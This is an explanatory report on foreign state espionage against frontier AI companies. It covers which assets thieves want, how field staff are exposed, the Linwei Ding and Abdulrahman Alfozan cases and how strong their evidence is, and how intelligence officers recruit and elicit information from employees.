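# Foreign espionage against AI companies and the protection of staff who work outside the office

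## What do AI companies hold that a foreign state would want, and who carries it outside the office?

Economic espionage is the theft of a company's secrets to benefit a foreign government. Spies have targeted chip makers for years, and AI companies now face the same problem. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) gives experts' view that AI developers could become bigger targets than chip or biotechnology firms.

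The companies that matter most here are the frontier labs, the few developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They guard their offices and servers, but many of their employees and contractors work elsewhere for part of the week, at customers' sites, abroad, at conferences or at home. These field staff take some of the company's secrets with them, on a laptop or in their heads.

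A state adversary is a foreign government, or someone acting for it, that tries to obtain a company's secrets or access without permission. It has more resources than an ordinary thief. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, estimates that a standard operation by a leading state-backed group involves up to about a hundred experienced people working for a year, with a budget of up to $10 million. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and defeating such operations.

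In espionage, an insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, for pay or under pressure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the term more broadly. Its *Insider Threat Mitigation* counts anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, and its *Defining Insider Threats* includes unwitting harm in the threat. The broader definition is useful for field staff because an engineer who talks too freely over dinner at a conference may mean no harm.

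Least privilege is the rule that each person and program gets only the access the work requires. For example, a salesperson can open customer records but not the training code. A company can apply the rule only if it knows what it has, which is why John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that AI developers should start by listing their proprietary data and who can access it. Some of the smaller companies he had advised had not thought about the problem at all.

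### What a thief gains from each asset

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer has already bought the chips, gathered the data and found the methods, so the thief gets the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost, according to earlier RAND work cited in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The thief can also strip out the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a malicious holder of stolen weights is not constrained by reputation, the law or customers as a developer is. However, the weight files are very large, which makes them awkward to carry off.

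Algorithmic secrets don't have this drawback. These are the unpublished methods for designing, training and running models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by when they apply: before and during the main training run, while the developer refines the model afterwards, and when the model is in use. Some can be explained in a few sentences. Their value is easiest to see in the computing power they save. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, over a year. A lab with this year's methods therefore gets roughly as much from one chip as a lab with last year's methods gets from nearly three. A thief who took one method would close only part of that gap, but the gain would carry over to later models.

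The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A state that stole this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable, even without stealing a finished model.

Source code often contains the same knowledge in working form. A person can explain an idea in conversation, but a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, so a thief needs a copy. A former Google engineer stole thousands of pages for the benefit of China, including software for advanced AI training and designs for custom hardware, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

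Code can also contain passwords and digital keys that a programmer forgot to remove. These are valuable mainly for what they give access to. Algorithmic secrets are kept in many places (code stores, shared documents, chat logs), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one set of stolen credentials might open several of them.

Business plans, including launch dates, prices, revenue forecasts and orders for computing power, are a less obvious target. A foreign government could pass them to a competitor in its own country, or use them to judge how soon a rival country will have a given capability. There is little evidence that states actually look for such plans. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that bad actors may want strategic information as well as technical information, and personal secrets to use for blackmail. He was giving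 his own judgement and named no case.

AI companies also hold information about governments. OpenAI sells to American intelligence agencies, and its *Federal Account Director, Intelligence Community* describes a salesperson who has to understand the agencies' priorities, budget cycles and classified contracts. A foreign intelligence service would want to know what each agency is buying and for which mission, even if its own country had no AI industry.

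### Why a stolen method is quicker to use than a stolen chip design

Andrew Grotto, a cyber official in the Obama and Trump White Houses, told Axios that AI innovations are code, which a thief can quickly put to new use. Someone who steals a chip maker's secrets, he said, still needs a factory and much else to build the hardware.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen training method is only valuable to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Using stolen weights takes less because the model is already trained, but running a large model for many users still requires a lot of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the importance of both methods and hardware. The RAND researchers cite it as evidence that clever methods can make up for weaker hardware, because its models came close to leading American ones with far less computing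 power. DeepSeek put the final training run of one model at $5.6 million, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

So Grotto's claim is strongest for a state that already has large data centres and competent engineers, though a state without them could still sell or pass on what it stole. The claim also depends on which method is stolen. Techniques for getting more out of a finished model, such as better instructions or software that lets the model use tools, take few resources to apply, and a small team could use them on a model that anyone can download. A secret that a competitor will discover independently in a few weeks is hardly worth an operation. AI companies also hold chip designs, as the Google case shows, and a thief does need a factory to use those.

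### Who takes it out of the building

The labs' own job advertisements are a good guide to what field staff do, but they contain little about passwords or permissions. Any account of which systems these staff can log in to is therefore partly an inference from their duties.

A forward deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation to build and run AI systems there. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes a job that involves travelling up to half the time, writing production code, and working directly with defence and intelligence officials. The company also looks for an active security clearance, a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer* describes a job with 25 to 50 per cent travel and work within customers' own systems. An engineer like this probably carries a company laptop with access to internal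 code and messages, plus a login issued by the customer, so a thief who got both could get into both organisations' systems. Both companies also ask these engineers to report back to the product teams, which gives them some idea of what is coming next. They have little obvious need for the model weights, but they know well how to make a finished model perform in practice, and that sort of method takes the least effort to reuse.

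Sales staff hold commercial information. The duties of OpenAI's *Account Director, Large Enterprise* include account plans, revenue forecasts and advising the product teams on the roadmap. Under least privilege, an account director would have access to the customer database and contracts but not to research code. The version of the job that serves intelligence agencies also involves frequent visits to classified sites.

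Executives and policy staff routinely meet foreign governments. OpenAI's *Head of Asia Pacific* describes a job that involves relationships with heads of state and ministers, and large computing projects with governments. Its *South America Lead, Global Affairs (Sao Paulo)* describes a job dealing with ministries and regulators in several countries and working with the research teams to align policy with technical roadmaps. People in these jobs carry negotiating positions, contacts and email, probably on a phone as much as on a laptop. Their assistants may know their movements in detail. OpenAI has advertised for an assistant in Washington who would manage the calendars of its government and national security leaders, including secure briefings and site visits, and look after the team's shared drives. This is mostly an office job, but anyone who reads those calendars knows where the leaders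 will be and whom they will meet.

Researchers at conferences are the field staff closest to the algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they travel with laptops containing research code and documentation, and that their drafts of talks and papers may describe protected methods. A researcher's login is also likely to reach code stores and experiment records that a salesperson's does not. Researchers' own knowledge is harder to protect, because people who publish for a living may not recognise which details are secret. Engineers in Anthropic's *Applied AI Engineer, Enterprise Tech* role also give talks and attend conferences, and they visit customers.

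Many other employees work remotely for part of the week. Anthropic expects its staff to be in an office at least 25 per cent of the time, and more for some roles. OpenAI asks for three days a week in the office in its advertisements for government engineers and salespeople. Employees at home generally need the same systems as those in the office, but don't have the protection of its guards and locked doors.

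Data-centre staff are a different case because they carry almost nothing off site but have physical access to almost all the equipment. OpenAI lists its *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* post as remote, but the job requires five days a week on site in Abilene, Texas, repairing servers, storage and GPUs (the chips that train and run models). The technician probably has a badge and a login to monitoring tools rather than to research documents. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a capable attacker with physical access to a machine can plant a device that allows access later, even where the data are encrypted.

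Contractors and other companies' employees also work in that space. The technician in Abilene works alongside staff from Oracle and the equipment makers, and OpenAI's *Site Operations Technician* helps arrange site access and coordinates outside vendors and contractors. Some of these outside workers may have no account on the AI company's network but still stand next to its machines. The RAND report describes an attack on Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in which thieves posed as janitors to install devices that record keystrokes.

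### Theft for a state, theft for a rival, and leaks

American law treats the theft of a company's files differently depending on whom the thief intends to benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that economic espionage, under section 1831 of the federal criminal code, requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. Ordinary trade secret theft, under section 1832, requires that the thief intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. Companies make this second kind of accusation against employees who leave for rivals. For example, xAI sued an engineer who had moved to OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files, according to Mint.

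A leak to the press usually fits neither description. According to the Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, a person who does not intend anyone to gain economically cannot be prosecuted under section 1832. An employee who gives a reporter documents out of conscience may still break a confidentiality agreement or another law, but is not a spy. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) ranks publishing the weights of a dangerous model as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can take the weights back and terrorists could use them.

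An employee's actions may not show whether he was working for a foreign state. The Google engineer had an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, according to the indictment that Axios described, so the same files could have served a private employer and a state. In 2026 federal authorities charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi employee of OpenAI, under a recording statute with trying to record audio through a device behind a television in a company conference room. Mint reported that his lawyer stressed that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or of acting as a foreign agent.

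## Which states have gone after AI companies, and how strong is the evidence?

The two best-documented cases concern China and Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, but the judge later threw out the part about China. An OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is awaiting trial for allegedly bugging a conference room, but prosecutors have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia. The public evidence on Russia, Iran and North Korea is thinner and mostly concerns other kinds of secrets.

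The strength of an accusation depends on who has tested it. A jury conviction means that jurors heard both sides and had no reasonable doubt, though it proves only what the charge required prosecutors to prove. A criminal charge presents only the prosecution's side and requires much less evidence than a conviction. Security firms and governments also publish attributions, which are judgements of who was behind an operation, but they often keep the evidence secret, so outsiders can't check it. The weight of a former employee's or consultant's opinion depends on what that person was in a position to see.

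### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the programs that connect them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged transfers of data out of its network, but copying the documents this way helped him avoid immediate detection.

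The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. Some covered Google's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit, down to the instructions for its main components. Others covered machines that hold another supplier's graphics chips, a Google-designed network card, and the software that gets thousands of chips to work on one job. All seven categories of trade secret in the indictment concerned hardware and the software that manages it, rather than model weights.

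Figures for the size of the theft vary. Prosecutors cited more than 1,000 files in the indictment and later counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives more than 2,000 pages. The lower page count probably covers only the documents that prosecutors presented as containing trade secrets.

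In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met Rongshu's investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for running large clusters of AI chips. In November he sent colleagues a document that described Google's platform and said they need only "replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

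On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted all the company's information, but did not mention the thousand files he had taken earlier. Later that month he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

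On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff cut off his access, searched the logs and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

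### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding faced one count of each kind for each category of secrets. Only the espionage counts required proof that he meant to help a foreign state or knew that he would. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

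In August, less than seven months after Ding's conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but upheld the seven theft convictions, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. A judge can acquit after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence.

The problem was that prosecutors told the jury Ding stole the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state came from later in 2023. In November he cited national AI policies in a presentation for investors. In December he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the state-sponsored schemes that reward people for bringing research to China, and wrote that his product would help China match international computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month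 set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. The prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime, which would have placed the theft closer in time to the evidence of intent. But Chhabria told them they hadn't presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said the prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

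The ruling is narrow. Prosecutors failed only to prove that Ding had the required knowledge or intent while he was copying the files. His own documents plainly show that by the end of 2023 he wanted the Chinese government's support and business. Nor does the law require that a government asked for the theft. Ding argued before the trial that it did, and Chhabria rejected the argument, Courthouse News reported. The prosecutors' failure still matters for anyone who cites the case as proof of Chinese state espionage. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors had tied him to Chinese technology companies rather than to the state itself. *AI Security Priorities* describes a theft for the benefit of China, but no conviction for that now stands.

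On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The usual range for such a case was zero to six months. The judge went above it because he thought it didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In August he seems to have thought it less systematic, as his ruling then used the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

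The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the government wins, the court could reinstate the jury's original verdict.

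### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Nearly everything public about the Alfozan case comes from prosecutors, and no jury has tested it. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who became a US permanent resident in 2020. He joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, with a $385,000 salary and a $2.2 million share grant, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

Between 17 August and 16 September 2026, Alfozan allegedly asked AI tools where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were being held in a certain room on the day he asked, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the criminal complaint. He also asked repeatedly about OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Officials from the ministry visited OpenAI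 on 9 September. Alfozan looked for information about the visit beforehand and for internal messages about it afterwards, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of the Financial Times' reporting. Investigators reported that he had access to a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

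Prosecutors allege that on 28 September he plugged a recorder into the back of a television in a room where executives discuss research, strategy and dealings with governments. In the days before, they say, he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that would run continuously or start when someone spoke, how to listen to it live and how to encrypt its memory card.

During a routine check on 30 September, OpenAI staff found the device wrapped in toilet paper. The company then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan on 5 October as he entered the room and apparently looked behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room. Security staff found a similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identity card.

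The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly one way to Riyadh with his wife and baby son. OpenAI dismissed him. The complaint charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He has pleaded not guilty.

A magistrate judge, Alex Tse, refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, although the Saudi consulate had offered to pay it and not to give him travel documents. The case then went to Judge Chhabria, who had tried Ding. In November Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence for a more serious charge.

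Prosecutors responded on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). He had sorted the files by date, transcribed some with AI and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document with terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 reported more than 160 hours of recordings over three weeks, including at least one meeting with a foreign government, which it did not name. Alfozan nevertheless left custody on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 25 November 2026).

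### How do three weeks of recordings fit a device installed on 28 September?

One recorder could not have made all 160 hours of recordings between its alleged installation and its discovery. Even running without a break from the start of 28 September to the end of 30 September, it would have captured only 72 hours. Antena 3 attributes all 160 hours to the device behind the television but does not explain how this fits with the alleged installation date.

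28 September was most likely the last of several times that Alfozan placed a recorder there. Cameras filmed him near the room eight times in September, according to Kikar HaShabbat. His bag contained a second recorder, and CBS News reported that his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms. He had also asked the chatbot how to recover recordings from a memory card after removing it. Collecting a recorder every few days, copying its card and putting it back would produce a well-sorted archive like the one prosecutors describe.

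A hidden device fits the evidence better than a phone or laptop, because the recordings total 160 hours over three weeks, or nearly eight hours a day, and prosecutors say that he had no right to attend many of these meetings and did not attend them. He could also have recorded some of the meetings with a phone or laptop. If the recordings began in early September, a microphone recorded OpenAI's executives for weeks before anyone checked behind the television.

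### What connects Alfozan with the Saudi state?

Prosecutors have described many contacts between Alfozan and people linked to the Saudi state, but no instruction from any of them. Throughout 2025 and 2026, he exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a national AI initiative, writing, "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" Alfozan agreed, but said he would wait until his shares vested. In August and September he was in touch with people at the communications ministry, including the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. After the arrest, his wife and son flew to Saudi Arabia on tickets that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought.

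Much of this would look the same if Alfozan were simply changing jobs. He was the only Saudi employee at OpenAI, and a government that wants to build an AI industry has good reason to court someone like him openly. Consulates also help citizens in custody. The recordings are harder to explain this way, though if he was about to join a Saudi AI project, he might have wanted inside knowledge to make himself valuable there. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. They say that he has no covert ties to the Saudi government and that prosecutors have shown no evidence that he worked for its intelligence services.

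Prosecutors have left Alfozan's motive open, writing that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The court filing does not state whether the royal told him to plant the recorder or steal information, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). The charge concerns only the interception of conversations, so a guilty verdict would not establish whether the Saudi government was involved.

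The proof was stronger in a case involving Twitter. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other crimes. An adviser to the man who is now crown prince had given him an expensive watch and at least $300,000, and Abouammo had looked up private information about the kingdom's critics. A colleague, whom prosecutors accused of looking into thousands of accounts, left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. Prosecutors could show the jury who paid Abouammo, how much, and for what, whereas in Alfozan's case they have made public a job offer and some plane tickets. Still, the Twitter case makes the suspicion more reasonable, because it shows that Saudi officials have recruited an insider at an American technology company before.

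### Accusations that no court has tested

The best-known break-in at a frontier AI lab has no proven link to any state. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the company was assessing its own breach, and no outside investigator has published evidence for or against its conclusion.

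Attributions to China are more common. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees phishing emails, without success. The White House has accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. A company can do this from outside, through ordinary accounts, so the accusation doesn't involve spies among the staff.

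On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms connected with it. It acted under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets and said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in a significant theft or benefited from one. The department didn't need a jury to approve this finding. The finding also doesn't fill the gap in the evidence that Chhabria identified, since a company can benefit from a theft without the Chinese state being involved.

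MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), but prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Ding had signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of the company in return for capital. Both could be true if the parties signed the agreement but the affiliate never provided the capital. China's commerce ministry rejected the whole accusation and said that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets.

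### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Iran appears in one American criminal case that involves an AI company. In 2026 a grand jury charged Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali with trade secret theft, conspiracy to commit it, and obstruction. The Justice Department said that the secrets came from Google and other technology companies, covered subjects including processor security and cryptography, and went partly to Iran. The cover of the *Indictment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the theft and conspiracy counts under section 1832, the law on ordinary trade secret theft, so prosecutors don't have to prove on those counts that anyone meant to help the Iranian government. If the allegations are true, they show that files taken by an insider can reach Iran, but they are weak evidence that Iran is seeking frontier models.

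The clearest Russian case concerns hacking tools. Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft for selling his employer's tools to a Russian broker, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on four people and three entities, some of them in Russia, for acquiring and distributing such tools. This is good evidence that a Russian buyer will pay an insider at an American company for software. Nobody has publicly proved that an AI company has an employee like Williams, though one could.

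North Korea is best known for placing remote workers in foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money. This shows that it can get access to companies, and it might become evidence of espionage if such a worker took a lab's secrets. According to the Ding indictment, Google automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to certain countries, such as China, North Korea and Iran. The rule suggests that Google's security staff feared these states, but it doesn't show that any of them had attacked the company.

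The shortage of public cases is hard to interpret. Russia may have less use for a training method than a country with more chips, or it may prefer to break in remotely, which rarely leads to a trial in the United States. Investigators may also find more Chinese cases partly because they look harder for them.

### Are spies already inside the labs?

Some people close to the industry think so. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, has said he is "90% certain" of it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of the American labs' research and code. Neither gave evidence that others could check.

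The number of known cases doesn't show how many spies there are, because nobody knows what share of them the companies catch. Two known cases suggest about four in all if companies catch half, and about a hundred if they catch one in fifty. It is also possible that neither Ding nor Alfozan was working for a state, which would leave no known spies. There could still be undetected ones, since a trained agent would be harder to catch than either man. Ding pitched his company at an investor conference under his own name, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his identity card.

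The cases show that a company may be slow to notice a breach. Google had guards, badge readers, transfer logs and restrictions on who could open the sensitive files, but it still took 19 months to find Ding's first upload. It might have taken longer if he hadn't uploaded more files in December 2023. OpenAI found the recorder in a routine check, but apparently only after weeks of recording. Companies also have reasons to keep incidents to themselves, as OpenAI did with the 2023 intrusion for more than a year. This suggests that there are cases the public doesn't know about, but it doesn't indicate how many involve foreign states.

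Coxon's figure is less extreme than it sounds if it means that at least one spy works somewhere in the industry. Suppose that 5,000 people have useful access and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The probability of at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the probability falls to about 22 per cent. Both rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones, so any confident answer depends mostly on a guess about how rare such people are.

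Andreessen's claim goes much further and is easier to doubt. A Chinese company that got fresh copies of American models' weights every night would have little reason to collect millions of answers from those models. If the White House is right that Chinese companies are distilling American models on an industrial scale, those companies probably lack the weights. The Chinese state could conceivably have the weights and not share them, but then China's AI industry would be getting little from the theft.

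American officials have been more cautious about the labs in general than about individual suspects. After Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, implied that the case had implications for national security, and prosecutors called it a national security concern. Both statements are reasons to investigate, but neither is a finding that a foreign service has agents throughout the labs. But after the verdict against Ding, an FBI assistant director said that he had stolen Google's secrets "on behalf of China's government", which is more than the charge required and more than the judge found that the evidence could support.

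Companies' early reassurances deserve similar caution. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing prosecutors have since reported contradicts this, but the statement did not cover what people said aloud in the conference room. When Google first investigated Ding, it found only a small part of what he had taken. It discovered the other thousand files three weeks after he signed an assurance that he had deleted everything.

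## How do foreign agents approach employees outside the office?

Intelligence services usually recruit people slowly, through someone who first appears to be a friend, client or colleague. American counterintelligence agencies have described this process for decades, mainly to warn government employees and defence contractors. There is much less public evidence about AI staff. Suspected Chinese hackers have sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and a Chinese start-up and a Saudi royal have courted engineers at Google and OpenAI. There seems to be no public case of a foreign service using romance, paid consulting or threats to relatives against an employee of a frontier lab, so expecting those methods means extrapolating from other industries.

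### How an intelligence officer recruits a source

Intelligence officers are employees of an intelligence service who find and manage sources, the people who secretly supply information. The Defense Security Service (DSS), which used to oversee security at American defence contractors, told them in a brochure that officers typically recruit a source after carefully assessing the person and patiently building a relationship.

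The officer begins by choosing a target, who need not be senior. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warns that foreign collectors may target anyone who has access to the information they want or knows the security procedures, including secretaries and executive assistants. According to the Department of the Interior's *Elicitation Recruitment Brochure*, foreign intelligence services use representatives of foreign defence firms who do business with American companies to identify, assess and approach potential sources. A forward deployed engineer meets customers, suppliers and visitors every working day. At this stage he might get an online connection request or hear a visitor ask who works on what. He has little chance of noticing anything wrong.

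The officer then tries to learn the person's needs and weaknesses, such as debts, a grudge against his manager or a strong attachment to another country. *Clearance Holders*, a guide for Americans with security clearances, describes how officers narrow a large number of contacts down to the one or two who may be susceptible. Most of the people they consider probably never find out. An employee might notice that a new acquaintance is unusually curious about his pay, his boss or his family.

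The officer may spend months building trust. He might buy dinners, help with a personal problem, or ask for small favours, such as an opinion on a published paper. These favours get the employee used to supplying information and receiving something in return. The friend may also be an access agent rather than the recruiter. The Federation of American Scientists' *CI Glossary*, a collection of American counterintelligence terms, defines this partly as someone whose relationship with a target provides a way to introduce another agent. One warning sign is a lopsided friendship, in which the other person asks a lot of questions, pays for everything and is vague about his own work.

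According to the DSS, the officer is fairly confident of the answer by the time he asks for something secret, and the target probably senses that the relationship is dubious. The Department of the Interior gives the same warning and adds that intelligence services almost never make these approaches on impulse. A US government text on the Federation of American Scientists website has nearly identical wording, so the agencies were probably repeating one text rather than reporting separate findings. The request is the easiest step to recognise, but reporting it is awkward for an employee who has already accepted gifts or said too much.

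If the employee agrees, the officer has to keep the relationship going. He sets new tasks, pays for results and arranges discreet ways to communicate. He can also threaten to expose what the employee has already done. Colleagues are more likely to notice something at this stage than earlier, because the employee may ask for files his job doesn't require or take trips he doesn't explain. A background check at hiring would miss all of this. According to Mint, Aviv Nahum, whose company sells insider-detection software, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust what the person does, which can miss a threat that develops over time.

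Approaching people while they are abroad is an old method. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) reports that the Soviet KGB had a manual called *The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, which the CIA later obtained and translated. The manual's title indicates that Soviet officers considered approaching Americans both at home and in countries that were neither the US nor the Soviet Union. An AI engineer who would be careful in Moscow or Beijing might be less careful in Singapore or Dubai.

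The Department of the Interior acknowledges that some Americans have started spying on their own initiative. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, applied to a Chinese talent programme himself. Training staff to recognise recruiters would have done little to stop him.

### Conversation with a new acquaintance

Elicitation is drawing out information through conversation that seems innocent. An officer can use it as part of a recruitment, or on its own to get a few facts. At a conference dinner, for example, a stranger might confidently describe a training method and get one detail wrong. A researcher who corrects him may reveal something unpublished without feeling that anyone asked for it. The technique works well for learning algorithmic secrets but is useless for copying model weights. The DSS warns that elicitation is hard to recognise and asks contractors to report any suspicious conversation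 so that specialists can assess it.

OpenAI's staff training includes a scenario in which a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work while making small talk. Mint described the scenario from the accounts of people familiar with the training. It gave no name or date, and nobody has published evidence that the scenario happened.

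The story shows how ordinary each part of an approach can look. Parents meet the same people at a playground every week, and most of them ask what the others do for a living. The child makes the stranger seem harmless and gives them a reason to come back. OpenAI has also warned its staff about people who listen in cafes, who don't need to talk to the employee. The warnings cover competitors as well as states, and employees at Anthropic and Google have heard similar ones.

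An acquaintance who keeps asking about unpublished work is more worth reporting than one who only asks what an employee does. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an employee's new acquaintances works for a foreign service. If all of them ask about work, the chance that any one of them is a spy is still one in 1,000. Now suppose that the spy keeps returning to unpublished details after the employee changes the subject, and that one in 50 of the others does the same. Out of 1,000 acquaintances, the persistent ones are the spy and about 20 innocent people, so the chance that a persistent acquaintance is a spy is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but as long as spies are rare, most reports will be false alarms. They will still be worth making if a company can compare them and see that the same stranger has approached several employees.

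### Job offers, consulting and invitations to speak

A job offer is a good pretext because it explains why a stranger wants to know exactly what someone can do. An interviewer can ask how a candidate solved a problem, and a candidate who wants the job has a reason to answer fully. The approaches to Ding and to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, both involved real jobs, but neither proves that an intelligence service was recruiting them. Ding's offer came after his first upload of Google's files, so it can't by itself explain why he started uploading them.

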